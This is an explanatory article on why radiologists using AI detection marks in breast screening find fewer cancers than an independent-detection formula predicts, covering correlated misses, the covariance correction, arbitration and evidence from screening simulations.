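# Why a reader assisted by AI finds fewer lesions than independent detection predicts

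## How clinicians use AI marks when they read an image

Computer-aided detection software analyses a medical image and marks suspicious places for a clinician to examine more closely. Products exist for chest X-rays, CT scans of the lungs and colon, and mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The clinician still decides what happens to the patient. Early versions were called CAD. Current ones use deep learning, a form of machine learning that extracts patterns from large collections of images, and are usually called AI. A clinician who works with such software finds fewer cancers than one would expect from how well each performs alone. The reasons lie in what the clinician and the software each do with an image. Breast screening is the natural example because it supplies most of the evidence.

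For example, a woman of 58 who feels well attends a routine breast screening appointment. A radiographer takes the standard four images, two of each breast. Her left breast contains a small cancer, visible as a faint mass that dense tissue partly hides. Her right breast contains some calcium in the wall of a blood vessel, which is harmless but shows up brightly. The reader, the clinician who interprets the images, looks through all four and then makes one decision, either to recall her for further tests or to tell her that the screen was clear.

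The mass is a lesion, a single area of abnormal tissue. The case is the woman's whole set of images from that visit, and it may contain several lesions or none. If the reader overlooks the mass but recalls the woman because of the calcium, researchers counting by case record a cancer found, while those counting by lesion record a miss. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts either method, depending on what the product is for, in its guidance on testing detection software with readers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022).

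### Counting what a reader finds

Suppose 1,000 women attend and 10 of them have cancer. The reader recalls 50 women, of whom 8 have cancer and 42 do not. The other two women with cancer get a clear result. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall, here 948 out of 990, or about 96%. The recall rate is the share of all women who have to come back, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

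The numbers in the example are invented but typical. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two periods of routine screening in the Grampian region of Scotland, which work out to 8 to 10 cancers found and 45 to 50 women recalled per 1,000 screened. Because so few of the women screened have cancer, a change in sensitivity affects far fewer women than an equal change in specificity. In the example, a reader who gains ten percentage points of sensitivity finds one more cancer, while a reader who loses one point of specificity recalls about ten more healthy women.

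Sensitivity is also hard to measure in a working service, because nobody knows at the time of screening which cancers were missed. Some of them surface later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due. The United Kingdom screens women every three years, so a study there has to wait that long for a full count. Many screening studies therefore report the cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, which needs no follow-up but doesn't count missed cancers. Laboratory studies avoid the wait by using old cases whose diagnosis is already known.

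A reader's sensitivity depends on the conditions they read under. The same person has an unaided sensitivity without AI and an aided sensitivity when the AI output is in view, and the aided sensitivity is not necessarily higher for every kind of cancer.

### From a score to a mark

The software scores each region of the image by how closely it resembles cancer. It then places an AI mark, often a circle or an outline, on every region that scores above a chosen cut-off. Many products also compute one score for the whole case.

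Suppose a cancer appears as a mass in the left breast and scores 46 out of 100, while calcium in the right breast scores 61. With a cut-off of 50, the software marks only the calcium. The cancer is then an unmarked lesion, even though the image has a mark on it. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) call a cancer "incorrectly marked" when the software has marked only other places, and keep "unmarked" for images with no marks at all. In both cases the reader gets no help in finding the cancer, but an image with no marks may give a stronger impression that all is well.

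A cut-off of 40 would mark both places, but it would also mark harmless shadows, scars and calcium in many healthy women. An AI system's standalone sensitivity, the share of cancers it marks with no reader involved, therefore depends on the cut-off and can't be interpreted without it. The system that de Vries and colleagues used came with four vendor settings, ranging from highest specificity to highest sensitivity.

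One also cannot compare cut-offs across products at face value. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, collected the settings from 13 studies. One product counted a case as positive at a score of 53.4 and another above 30, while the cut-offs for a third were close to 10, the top of its scale. Research groups also chose their cut-offs for different reasons. Some kept the vendor's default. One set the cut-off so that the software would flag about 4% of women, and another so that it would send as many cases to discussion as two human readers had. In one study, the researchers chose the cut-off afterward using the same cases they tested it on, which tends to overstate the software's performance.

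### Noticing and judging

A reader can miss the cancer in this woman's left breast at either of two stages. At the noticing stage, the reader looks at the faint mass without noticing it, or never looks at that part of the breast. At the judging stage, the reader sees the mass but decides it is harmless, perhaps because it looks like overlapping normal tissue or looks the same as on the woman's last mammogram. The screening record is the same in both cases and shows a woman with cancer who was not recalled.

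Developers first intended detection software only to help readers notice features. CAD for mammograms has been available since 1998, and *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes its purpose as alerting readers to features they might otherwise overlook. The reader still had to decide what those features were and whether they called for a recall. This division of work suited early CAD, which marked most mammograms, so a mark was a reason to look but only weak evidence of cancer.

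In a 2022 companion guidance, the US FDA still distinguishes software that directs attention to parts of an image from software that also assesses disease. Its example of the second kind is a program that marks nodules on a lung scan and gives each one a probability of malignancy. A mammography product that shows a suspicion score next to each mark comes close to this, because the reader can use the score to judge the marked area as well as to find it.

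Even with the older software, readers used the marks to decide on recall as well as to direct their attention. Alberdi and colleagues watched readers at work and asked them to think aloud. The readers had been told to treat a mark as a cue for attention and then rely on their own judgement. One reader, faced with dense breast tissue, said that without the mark she would probably not have recalled the patient, but now she probably would. Others took the lack of a mark as a reason against recall.

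Both a mark and its absence can therefore affect how the reader handles the faint mass. If the reader has overlooked the mass, a mark only draws attention to it. The reader must still judge it, and may dismiss it as another false alarm after seeing many that morning. If the reader has noticed the mass but is undecided, a mark may tip the decision towards recall, and the absence of a mark may tip it against recall. If the reader has overlooked the mass and the software hasn't marked it, nothing in the process draws anyone's attention to it.

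### Three ways to bring AI into the reading

The oldest arrangement is second-reader use. The reader searches the images and forms an opinion without help, then switches on the marks, checks whether they point to anything overlooked, and revises the opinion if necessary. The name causes confusion because in much of Europe two people read every mammogram, and "the second reader" means the second of them. Second-reader use of AI may involve only one person, who looks twice.

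In concurrent use, the reader can consult the marks at any time during the search. This saves a step, but the reader no longer forms an opinion before seeing the software's output, which may change how they search. Sossavi and colleagues call this arrangement an overlay because the software annotates the image and the reader alone makes the decision.

The third possibility is to run the AI as a separate reading. The software scores the case as positive or negative against a cut-off, and the service combines that result with the reader's decision. Under the simplest rule, the service recalls the woman if either result is positive. More often, a third reader or a small panel looks at the images and settles any disagreement. This arbitration spares many healthy women a recall, but it also means that the arbitrators can dismiss a cancer that only the AI flagged.

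In the GEMINI study, which de Vries and colleagues ran in Grampian in 2023, two people read each case as usual and settled their decision without seeing the AI output. The service released the AI result, including the regions of interest, only when the readers had cleared a woman whom the software flagged. Reviewers then considered whether to recall her after all, so in this live arrangement the AI could add recalls but not cancel them.

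Some services also use the score to decide how many people read a case, which is called triage. A service can combine triage with concurrent use. According to Sossavi and colleagues, MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, sent cases scoring 1 to 7 to one reader without displaying marks, cases scoring 8 or 9 to one reader who could see marks, and cases scoring 10 to two readers who could see them. A reader who knows this rule can take an image without marks as a sign that the software found little that looked suspicious.

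All three ways have a place in current practice or regulation, but not an equal one. In March 2026, De Vries and colleagues listed routine or clinical use of AI in some clinics in the United States and Hungary and in the Danish Capital Region's screening programme. Concurrent use fits most easily where a single person reads each mammogram, as is typical in the United States. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the most common design replaced one of two human readers with a separate AI reading and had a person arbitrate, but most of these studies were simulations on stored images. Second-reader use remains a category in the FDA's 2022 guidance, which describes how to test products sold only for that purpose.

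The United Kingdom is now trying two arrangements side by side. EDITH, a randomised trial in the national screening programme, is to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*. The trial's public register entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups of women. The first gets the usual two human readers. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, the software scores the images before anyone reads them. A low score sends the case to one reader, a high score sends it to two, and a very high score always leads to arbitration. Readers in this third group know the AI result while they read, so their use of AI is concurrent. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes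 a further, temporary variant, in which two people may read in the standard way and also take the AI result into account while a centre gets used to the software.

In all of these arrangements, the hope is that AI will catch cancers the reader misses, acting as "a second pair of eyes", as Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, put it in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. If the reader and the software missed cancers independently of each other, very few would escape both. Whether the hope is justified depends on how often the AI marks the cancers that the reader would have missed, whether the reader still searches the unmarked parts of the image as carefully as before, and whether a correct mark leads to a recall.

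## How the independent-detection estimate is calculated and what it assumes

Suppose 100 of the women screened have cancer. A reader working alone recalls 80 of them, and the AI working alone marks the cancer in 90. How many cancers the two find together depends on how well the AI does on the 20 that the reader misses. If it does as well on those as on cancers in general, it marks 90% of them, or 18. Together they then find 98 of the 100 cancers, missing 2.

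The general rule is to multiply the two miss rates and subtract the product from one:

combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − reader sensitivity) × (1 − AI sensitivity)

If the reader detects 80% of cancers and the AI detects 90%, the independent-detection estimate of their combined sensitivity is 1 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.98, or 98%. The calculation multiplies the two miss rates to get the chance that both miss a cancer. This is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning the AI's chance of missing a cancer stays at 10% even when the reader has missed it.

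Engineers use the same calculation for a machine with a backup part. It needs only the detection rate of each detector, and the two rates can come from separate studies. It predicts large gains even from detectors with modest rates. If two detectors each find 70% of cancers, it predicts that they will find 91% together.

### What has to be true for the estimate to hold

A second route to the same 98% makes the assumptions easier to see. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, divided cancers into those the software marks and those it doesn't, and gave the reader a separate failure rate for each group. In terms of sensitivity, their equation reads:

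aided sensitivity = (share marked × share of marked cancers recalled) + (share unmarked × share of unmarked cancers recalled)

This equation holds for any reader and any software, because it only adds up two groups. In the example, the AI marks 90 cancers and leaves 10 unmarked. To reach 98, the reader must recall all 90 of the marked cancers and 8 of the 10 unmarked ones. That takes three assumptions:

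1. Reader and AI misses are statistically independent. The unaided reader therefore finds 80% of the cancers that the AI leaves unmarked, the same share as for cancers overall.
2. The reader searches for and judges unmarked cancers as before, and so still finds those 8 when the AI output is in view.
3. Every correct mark leads to recall, including the marks on the 18 cancers that the reader would have missed alone.

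Strigini and colleagues didn't expect the reader's and software's misses to be independent, even when the two work separately. Working separately ensures only that neither influences the other on a given mammogram. If the mammograms that are hard for one also tend to be hard for the other, both will miss the same cancer more often than the product of their miss rates predicts, and the equation needs a covariance term to account for the difference. The researchers also doubted that readers would perform the same with the software as without it.

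The formula has no separate term for the reader's judgement, so it is easy to overlook its assumption that every correct mark leads to recall. Strigini and colleagues model that judgement separately. In their first model, the AI only helps the reader notice lesions, and the reader judges them alone. Suppose the reader's 20 misses consist of 10 cancers never noticed and 10 noticed but judged harmless. The AI marks 9 of the 10 unnoticed cancers. If the reader judges those as well as any others, 8 of the 9 lead to a recall. The 10 cancers the reader dismissed stay missed, because a mark only points to a place the reader has already noticed. The reader and AI together then find 88 cancers instead of the 98 the formula predicts, even though their failures to notice cancers are independent.

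A prediction of 88% would be more consistent for software intended only to draw attention, as early CAD was. The other ten percentage points depend on marks changing the reader's mind about what a feature is. Better software alone can't remove this limit, because even if an AI marked every cancer, the aided sensitivity would equal the share of marked cancers that readers recall.

### Counting the overlap instead of assuming it

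Researchers who have both the reader's decision and the AI output for the same cancers can get the either-detects count without multiplying anything. They count, case by case, the cancers that the reader, the AI or both found. Usually the reader's decision comes from an archive, and the researchers run the AI on the stored images.

The table shows two ways in which the 100 cancers could divide up. In both, the reader finds 80 and the AI marks 90.

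| Cancers out of 100 | Independent misses | Some shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 72 | 75 |
| Found by the reader only | 8 | 5 |
| Marked by the AI only | 18 | 15 |
| Missed by both | 2 | 5 |
| **Found by at least one** | **98** | **95** |

With these two sensitivities, the total could be anywhere from 90, if the AI marks everything the reader finds, to 100, if the two never miss the same cancer. The either-detects count finds the actual total by counting the cancers directly, so it doesn't require statistical independence.

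The count still requires the other two assumptions, because the reader in the archive had no AI output to react to. The total reaches 95 only if the same reader, with the AI's marks in view, would still find the 5 cancers that the AI left unmarked and would recall all 15 that only the AI found. If the reader instead finds 3 of those 5 and recalls 9 of those 15, the total drops to 87, which is 7 more than the reader found alone rather than 15 more. Only a study in which people read with the AI output in view can measure the actual total, and such a study needs none of the three assumptions.

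The total also depends on whether researchers count by case or by lesion, and the two counts can differ widely even for human reviewers. In *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that had been read as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before the women's cancers were found. The radiologists recommended further imaging in 313 cases but identified the precise place where the cancer later appeared in only 177.

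### An early estimate from missed cancers

An influential form of the either-detects count starts from cancers that readers are known to have missed. Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000) applied it to CAD in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*. They gathered 1,083 cancers found by screening at 13 facilities and obtained the previous screening mammogram for 427 of them. Looking back, they could see the cancer on 286 of these earlier mammograms (67%).

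Hindsight makes a faint shadow easier to see, so panels of radiologists then reviewed the earlier images blind. The panels judged that 115 women should have been recalled the first time. The CAD system had correctly marked 89 of those 115 cancers, or 77%. Warren Burhenne and colleagues calculated the original radiologists' sensitivity as 79% by dividing the 427 cancers found by the total of 427 found and 115 missed. They concluded that CAD could cut the miss rate by 77%. Adding the 89 marked cancers to the 427 gives a combined sensitivity of 95%.

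The blind panels made this estimate more careful than one based on every cancer visible in hindsight, which would have included 171 more. But the denominator counts 115 cancers twice, once as found and once as missed, because the missed cancers are earlier appearances of cancers already among the 427. And although a panel would have recalled these women, the original radiologist might have looked at the marked spot and still decided not to.

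Fourteen radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before the CAD system arrived and 7.6% afterwards, which led to the conclusion that sensitivity could rise with no increase in recalls. But the predicted rise in sensitivity came from laying marks over old images and counting every correct one as a cancer found, while the steady recall rate came from working radiologists who were free to dismiss marks. CAD of that period marked most mammograms, so readers whose recall rate stayed level must have dismissed the great majority of marks. The estimate does not account for how many correct marks they dismissed along with the false ones.

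Public accounts could obscure this gap. The Radiological Society of North America's 2004 press release, *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*, reported that CAD had marked 71% of the cancers that two readers had missed. The text described a "potential" to identify these cancers, but the headline presented an increase in detection as fact. Results from routine screening later tested whether that potential led to increased detection.

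### Simulated second readers on archived screens

Recent simulations apply the either-detects count to whole screening populations. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on stored images from 115,973 women at five British screening services. They counted 2,001 cancers over 39 months of follow-up, including interval cancers and those found at the next screen. Against this total, the first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7% and the AI 54.1%. Both figures are low because many of these cancers were found only years after the images were taken.

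Kelly and colleagues then replaced the archived second reader with the AI. Cancer detection rose from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women (17.7%) with arbitration of every recall, and from 8.5 to 10.2 (20.2%) with arbitration of disagreements only. The human and AI together found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two had found.

The formula also overestimates the count in these data. Sensitivities of 43.7% and 54.1% give an independent-detection estimate of 74%, but the rate of 10.2 per 1,000 is about 59% of all the cancers. The formula is therefore about 15 percentage points too high even before any reader could ignore a mark or search less carefully.

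The assumption of unchanged reading is fairly mild in this design. If a service runs the AI as a separate reading, the first reader never sees its marks, though they might still work differently knowing that their partner is now a machine. The assumption that correct flags lead to recall matters more. Kelly and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied how people interact with the AI, and that they could follow cancers only as far as arbitration and the assessment clinic. Their 17.7% is an increase in cancers that reach the next stage, although their abstract describes it as an increase in detection.

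*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, added the missing arbitration stage. It used the same AI system and archived screens from 45,602 women at two London centres. It also combined the first reader's original decision with the AI result, but 22 readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. They saw the current images and any from the previous screen, then the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks together. For comparison, pairs of readers also arbitrated cases from the original two-human pathway.

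| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity if either flag counts as a recall | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity if either flag counts as a recall | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the pairing with AI was almost ten percentage points more sensitive than two humans. Afterwards, its lead was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the lost advantage was in cancers that the original screening had missed. In the AI pathway, sensitivity fell from 32.4% to 8.8% for interval cancers and from 34.0% to 8.1% for cancers found at the next screen.

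The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 women whom it had correctly flagged. Warren and colleagues had the cancer's location for 84 of these women. In 36 of them the AI had marked only other places, and in the other 48 it had correctly marked at least one cancer, often alongside false marks elsewhere. The simple count therefore overstated the likely benefit, because it included women flagged only for marks in the wrong place and relied on the assumption that arbitrators would always accept correct marks. The setting may have affected the arbitrators' decisions, since only one of the 22 readers had used AI before and their decisions affected no patient. Even so, Warren and colleagues stated that simulated arbitration cannot fully predict how people will weigh a human and an AI opinion together.

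Sossavi and colleagues describe three earlier simulations, by the teams of Sharma, Marinovich and Elhakim, in which the AI replaced the second reader. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, the simulation used the historical arbitration decision or, if there was none, the original second reader's decision. This rule leaves the AI almost no way to add cancers to those originally detected. If both original readers missed a cancer, there was no arbitration, so the second reader's decision to clear the woman stands even if the AI flags the cancer.

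The results fit that design. Sharma's team, using 275,900 screens, estimated detection at 9.72 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 10.12 with two human readers, and Marinovich's team estimated 6.37 and 6.97. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Kelly and colleagues, because the screening programmes and AI products differ. But much of the gap between a predicted gain of 18% and a loss of 4% to 9% may come from how each simulation treats a cancer that only the AI has flagged. Counting every such cancer as found assumes that readers always accept the AI's flag, while reusing readers' old decisions gives the flag almost no influence on the result.

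Even two human readers detect fewer cancers than the formula predicts when one of them makes the final decision. The cases in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* included far more cancers than normal screening would, and a second reader made the final decision after either a radiologist or the AI had read first. Radiologists reading first had an average sensitivity of 84.3%, and the AI had 83.6%. If the second readers were about as sensitive as the first, the formula predicts roughly 97% for either pairing. The final sensitivity was 90.7% after a human first reading and 85.2% after an AI one.

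### The cost in healthy women recalled

The estimate assumes that no one overrules a correct mark. A screening service could guarantee this by recalling every woman whom the reader or the AI flagged, but it would then also recall every woman flagged by mistake.

In the earlier example of 1,000 women, the reader alone recalls 8 of the 10 with cancer and 42 of the 990 without. Suppose an AI marks 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If its errors are independent of the reader's, the pair finds 9.8 cancers on average, nearly two more than the reader alone. It also recalls about 95 more healthy women, raising total recalls from 50 to about 147. Multiplying the two miss rates lowers the share of cancers missed, but the same calculation multiplies the two specificities, which can only lower specificity.

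The same calculation can be done with real readings, using figures from Warren and colleagues. Recalling every woman flagged by the first reader or the AI would have meant recalling about 127 per 1,000, while the actual recall rate after arbitration was 39 per 1,000. Even compared with two human readers under the same rule, the AI pairing would have recalled about 1,390 more healthy women to find about 70 more cancers, or about 20 for each additional cancer. Specificity would have fallen from 91.3% to 88.2%, so over a third more healthy women would have been recalled.

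Recalling more women doesn't always find more cancers. Sossavi and colleagues report a German simulation of 17,884 screens by Heywang-Köbrunner's team, which counted a woman as recalled if one reader or the AI flagged her. The recall rate was 25.5%, compared with 13.4% for conventional double reading, but the cancer detection rate was the same. The 25.5% is a maximum, because the simulation had no consensus stage to remove false alarms. In a Turkish simulation by Seker's team, the same rule recalled slightly fewer women than double reading (6.1% against 6.3%) and found somewhat more cancers, though neither difference was statistically significant. Seker's team set the cut-off on its own test cases, so the trade-off would probably be worse elsewhere.

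The number of healthy women recalled also depends heavily on how many false marks the software makes. The Google system placed 0.12 false marks per healthy woman's case, whereas an earlier British study of CAD, cited by Warren and colleagues, found 1.59 per case. At that rate, a service that recalled every marked woman would have recalled most of the women it screened. The 95% sensitivity calculated from Warren Burhenne's counts therefore requires readers to dismiss almost every false mark and no correct ones.

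## Why reader and AI miss some of the same lesions even when they work apart

A cancer hidden behind dense tissue is hard for both a radiologist and software analysing the same image to detect. This shared difficulty makes the independent-detection estimate too high even for a reader who never sees the AI output.

A reader and an AI miss some of the same lesions partly because of the image itself. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis by Gommers (2026), lists several reasons why a cancer may not show on a mammogram. Other tissue may overlap it, the radiographer may have positioned the breast poorly, the lesion may lie outside the imaged area, or the cancer may have grown only after the screening. These problems affect both the reader and the AI, while other causes of error, such as fatigue or an interruption, affect only the reader.

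Strigini and colleagues distinguish two benefits of a second search. It protects against random lapses, because two searchers are unlikely to both miss the same lesion by accident. It also protects against systematic errors, to the extent that the second searcher has different weaknesses from the first. The independent-detection estimate in effect assumes that all errors are random.

### An invented example with easy and hard cancers

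Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 cancers are easy to find and 200 are hard, and that the reader and the AI miss cancers independently within each group. These numbers, and the miss rates in the table, are invented for illustration.

| | Easy (800) | Hard (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader misses | 40 (5%) | 120 (60%) | 160 (16%) |
| AI misses | 16 (2%) | 100 (50%) | 116 (11.6%) |
| Both miss | 0.8 | 60 | 60.8 (6.1%) |

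Multiplying the overall miss rates, 16% and 11.6%, predicts that the reader and AI will miss the same 1.9% of cancers, for a combined sensitivity of 98.1%. The true sensitivity is 93.9%, so the pair misses about 61 of every 1,000 cancers instead of the predicted 19.

The error comes from pooling easy and hard cancers. Hard cancers make up a fifth of all cancers but three quarters of those the reader misses (120 of 160). A cancer the reader misses is therefore probably hard, and the AI has a 38% chance of missing it too, compared with 11.6% for all cancers. The AI misses fewer than 7% of the 840 cancers that the reader finds, which are mostly easy.

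Researchers can check real data for the same pattern by comparing how often the AI marks cancers the reader missed with how often it marks cancers the reader found. If misses were independent, the two rates would be equal. In the example, the AI marks 62% of the cancers the reader missed and 93% of those the reader found, a difference that its overall standalone sensitivity of 88.4% does not show.

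The gap between the estimate and the true figure also depends on the mix of cases. If only 10% of the cancers were hard and the miss rates in each class stayed the same, the formula would give 99.3% and the true figure would be 96.9%. The gap would shrink from 4.2 percentage points to 2.4. An overlap measured on one set of cases may not hold for another, especially if researchers chose the cases for a test.

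### The covariance formula

In the model where the AI only helps the reader notice lesions, which they call "parallel detection", Strigini and colleagues add a correction to the multiplication:

probability that both miss = (reader's average miss rate × AI's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the two miss rates rise and fall together from one class of cancer to another. In each class, the reader's miss rate is some amount above or below the reader's average, and the AI's is some amount above or below the AI's average. The covariance is the product of these two differences, averaged over all cancers.

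For easy cancers in the example, the reader's miss rate is 11 points below average and the AI's is 9.6 points below. For hard cancers, the rates are 44 and 38.4 points above average. Multiplying the reader's difference by the AI's gives a positive number in both groups, and the weighted average of these products is 0.042. Adding this to the product of the average miss rates, 0.019, gives 0.061, the 6.1% in the table.

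The simple multiplication is correct when the covariance is zero, as it is if the AI does equally well on every class of cancer, even if the reader doesn't. If the covariance is positive, the reader and the AI tend to fail on the same cancers, so the pair misses more than the formula predicts. If it is negative, the AI tends to do well where the reader does badly, so the pair misses fewer than predicted.

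The calculation uses classes of cancer because a single cancer doesn't give a usable miss rate. A program normally returns the same output for the same image, so the AI's miss rate on any one image is either 0% or 100%. Researchers have to group similar cancers to estimate a rate, and the result depends on how they group them. Strigini and colleagues doubted whether anyone could estimate the covariance of failures to notice, since a reader does not notice and judge in separate, observable steps. The covariance of misses in the final decision is easier to estimate. If the reader and the AI have read the same cases separately, researchers can take the fraction of cancers that both missed and subtract the product of the two miss rates.

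The formula comes from research on software reliability. Engineers who need a dependable program, for example to shut down a nuclear reactor, sometimes run two versions written by separate teams, so that either can order the shutdown. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews experiments that tested whether such versions fail independently. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems of three versions that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

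Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already proposed in 1985 that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so teams that never communicate still tend to go wrong on the same ones. In their model, the chance that two versions of a program both fail equals the variance in difficulty plus the square of the average failure rate. A variance can't be negative, so the versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard. In a small example by Littlewood and colleagues, one version fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as many.

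Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to versions written by different methods, which may tend to fail on different inputs. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. This extension suits a human reader and a program better, since they examine an image in different ways. Littlewood and colleagues regard a negative value as possible but see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. Their main practical conclusion is that engineers must measure how far failures depend on each other. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied closely related mathematics to searching for software faults with several techniques, a task more like reading a mammogram. There too, the benefit of combining techniques depended on how good each one was and how far their results depended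 on each other.

### Overlap between AI and unaided readers

The detection rates in the British simulation by Kelly and colleagues imply that the AI flagged about 89% of the cancers the first reader found, but only about 27% of those the reader missed. If the AI and the reader had detected cancers independently, both figures would have been 54%, the AI's overall sensitivity. The covariance is about 0.15, more than three times that in the invented example.

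Much of this overlap probably comes from cancers that were barely visible or invisible on the image. The two original readers detected only about half of the cancers the study counted. Gommers cites earlier research in which 20% to 50% of cancers were visible in hindsight on the previous screening mammogram. If that range applies to the half the readers missed, between a quarter and two fifths of all the cancers in the simulation were invisible at screening.

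A group of that size could account for most or all of the gap. If neither the reader nor the AI could detect 39% of the cancers, and their misses were independent on the remaining 61%, together they would find 59% of the total, as they did. Since 39% is near the top of the plausible range, some of the overlap may instead come from cancers that were visible but difficult. The published totals can't separate these two explanations. The difference matters because better software might find faint cancers that readers overlook, but not those that left no trace on the image.

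Results for interval cancers support the same conclusion. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI, the first reader or both flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, so the AI can't have flagged more than that. According to studies that Gommers cites, 17% to 58% of interval cancers are visible in hindsight on the earlier mammogram, and experts class 14% to 35% as missed, meaning they looked suspicious enough that the reader should have acted. The rest showed minimal signs or none.

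Warren Burhenne and colleagues reported a figure of 77% for early CAD, far higher than 27%, but it covers only missed cancers that blind panels had judged worth recalling. This excluded cancers that radiologists couldn't see and many that were just hard to see. The figure is useful for estimating how often CAD would have marked a cancer that a careful reader could have acted on, but the formula needs the AI's detection rate for everything that a reader misses. The share of missed cancers that an AI finds is hard to interpret without knowing who decided which cancers had been missed, and how.

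### Pairs of human readers

Two people who read the same mammogram also find some of the same lesions difficult, and double reading has produced far more data on such pairs than there is on a reader paired with AI. Gommers analysed about 3.2 million routine screens from Sweden, England and Norway, each read by two people. A pair counted as having found a cancer if either reader flagged the case, whatever a later consensus meeting or arbitrator decided. The formula counts detections the same way, so its predictions can be compared directly with these results.

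| | Sweden | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity of one reader | 63.0% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Formula's prediction for two | 86.3% | 95.2% | 91.1% |
| Measured average for pairs | 70.3% | 83.0% | 81.6% |
| Share of one reader's misses that the other flagged | 20% | 22% | 38% |

The first and third rows are Gommers's figures. The other rows are calculated from them and are approximate, because Gommers averaged over readers in one row and over pairs in the other. The formula's results are still clearly too high in all three countries, by 9 to 16 percentage points. In Sweden, a second reader flagged only one in five of the cancers that a colleague had missed, even though the average reader there found 63% of all cancers.

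Shared difficulty explains only part of this overlap. At most English centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision and may have been influenced by it. The second reader was blinded at most Swedish centres, and both readers always were in Norway, so the Norwegian pairs give the cleanest measurement. Their sensitivity came closest to the prediction but still fell more than nine percentage points short. Norwegian readers may also have flagged cases more freely, since a suspicion score of 2 out of 5 was enough to flag a case and a consensus meeting reviewed every flagged case before the woman was recalled.

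The true overlap between human readers may be larger than the table suggests, because the data omit some cancers that both readers missed. Such a cancer was counted only if it was diagnosed before the next screen, or within 18 to 24 months in Sweden, and the English records of these interval cancers were incomplete.

Gommers also built a statistical model of these readings that resembles Eckhardt and Lee's. In it, the chance that a reader flags a mammogram depends on the mammogram's difficulty, which is the same for every reader, and on the reader's own tendency to flag cases. For the Norwegian data, the model gives a sensitivity of 69.5% for a single reader and 80.7% for a randomly chosen pair, whereas the formula predicts 90.7% for the pair. Differences in difficulty between cases are enough to reproduce a shortfall of about the observed size. However, Gommers fitted the model to the same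 screens, so this isn't an independent test. The model's predictions of how often particular pairs would disagree about a cancer were also only moderately accurate, because most pairs had read few cancers together.

It is harder to tell whether an AI shares more or fewer of a reader's misses than a second person does. In Kelly's data, the formula overestimated the human-AI pair's sensitivity by about 15 points, which is within the range for human pairs, but many of those cancers surfaced years later. In the comparison by Warren and colleagues, the human-AI pair was almost ten points more sensitive than two humans before arbitration. This doesn't show that the AI's misses overlapped less with the reader's, because a more sensitive partner finds additional cancers even when its misses are just as closely correlated with the reader's. The AI pair also flagged more healthy women, and in Kelly's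 study the same system was more sensitive than the first reader.

### What would reduce the overlap

The invented example can show how much it matters which cancers an AI misses. The table pairs the same reader, who misses 5% of easy cancers and 60% of hard ones, with four AIs. The first AI comes from the original example.

| AI | Misses, easy | Misses, hard | Standalone sensitivity | Combined sensitivity |
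|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak where the reader is weak | 2% | 50% | 88.4% | 93.9% |
| Equally good on both classes | 11.6% | 11.6% | 88.4% | 98.1% |
| Strong where the reader is weak | 14% | 2% | 88.4% | 99.2% |
| Equally good on both, but less sensitive | 20% | 20% | 80.0% | 96.8% |

The first three AIs have the same standalone sensitivity, but the reader and the AI both miss 61 cancers per 1,000 with the first and 8 with the third. The fourth is clearly worse on its own than the first, but it works better with this reader. Strigini and colleagues similarly thought CAD could be very useful if it were especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest, even if it were much less good at detecting most others. They hoped modelling would identify cases in which a designer should accept a less effective machine because it fails on different cancers than its users do.

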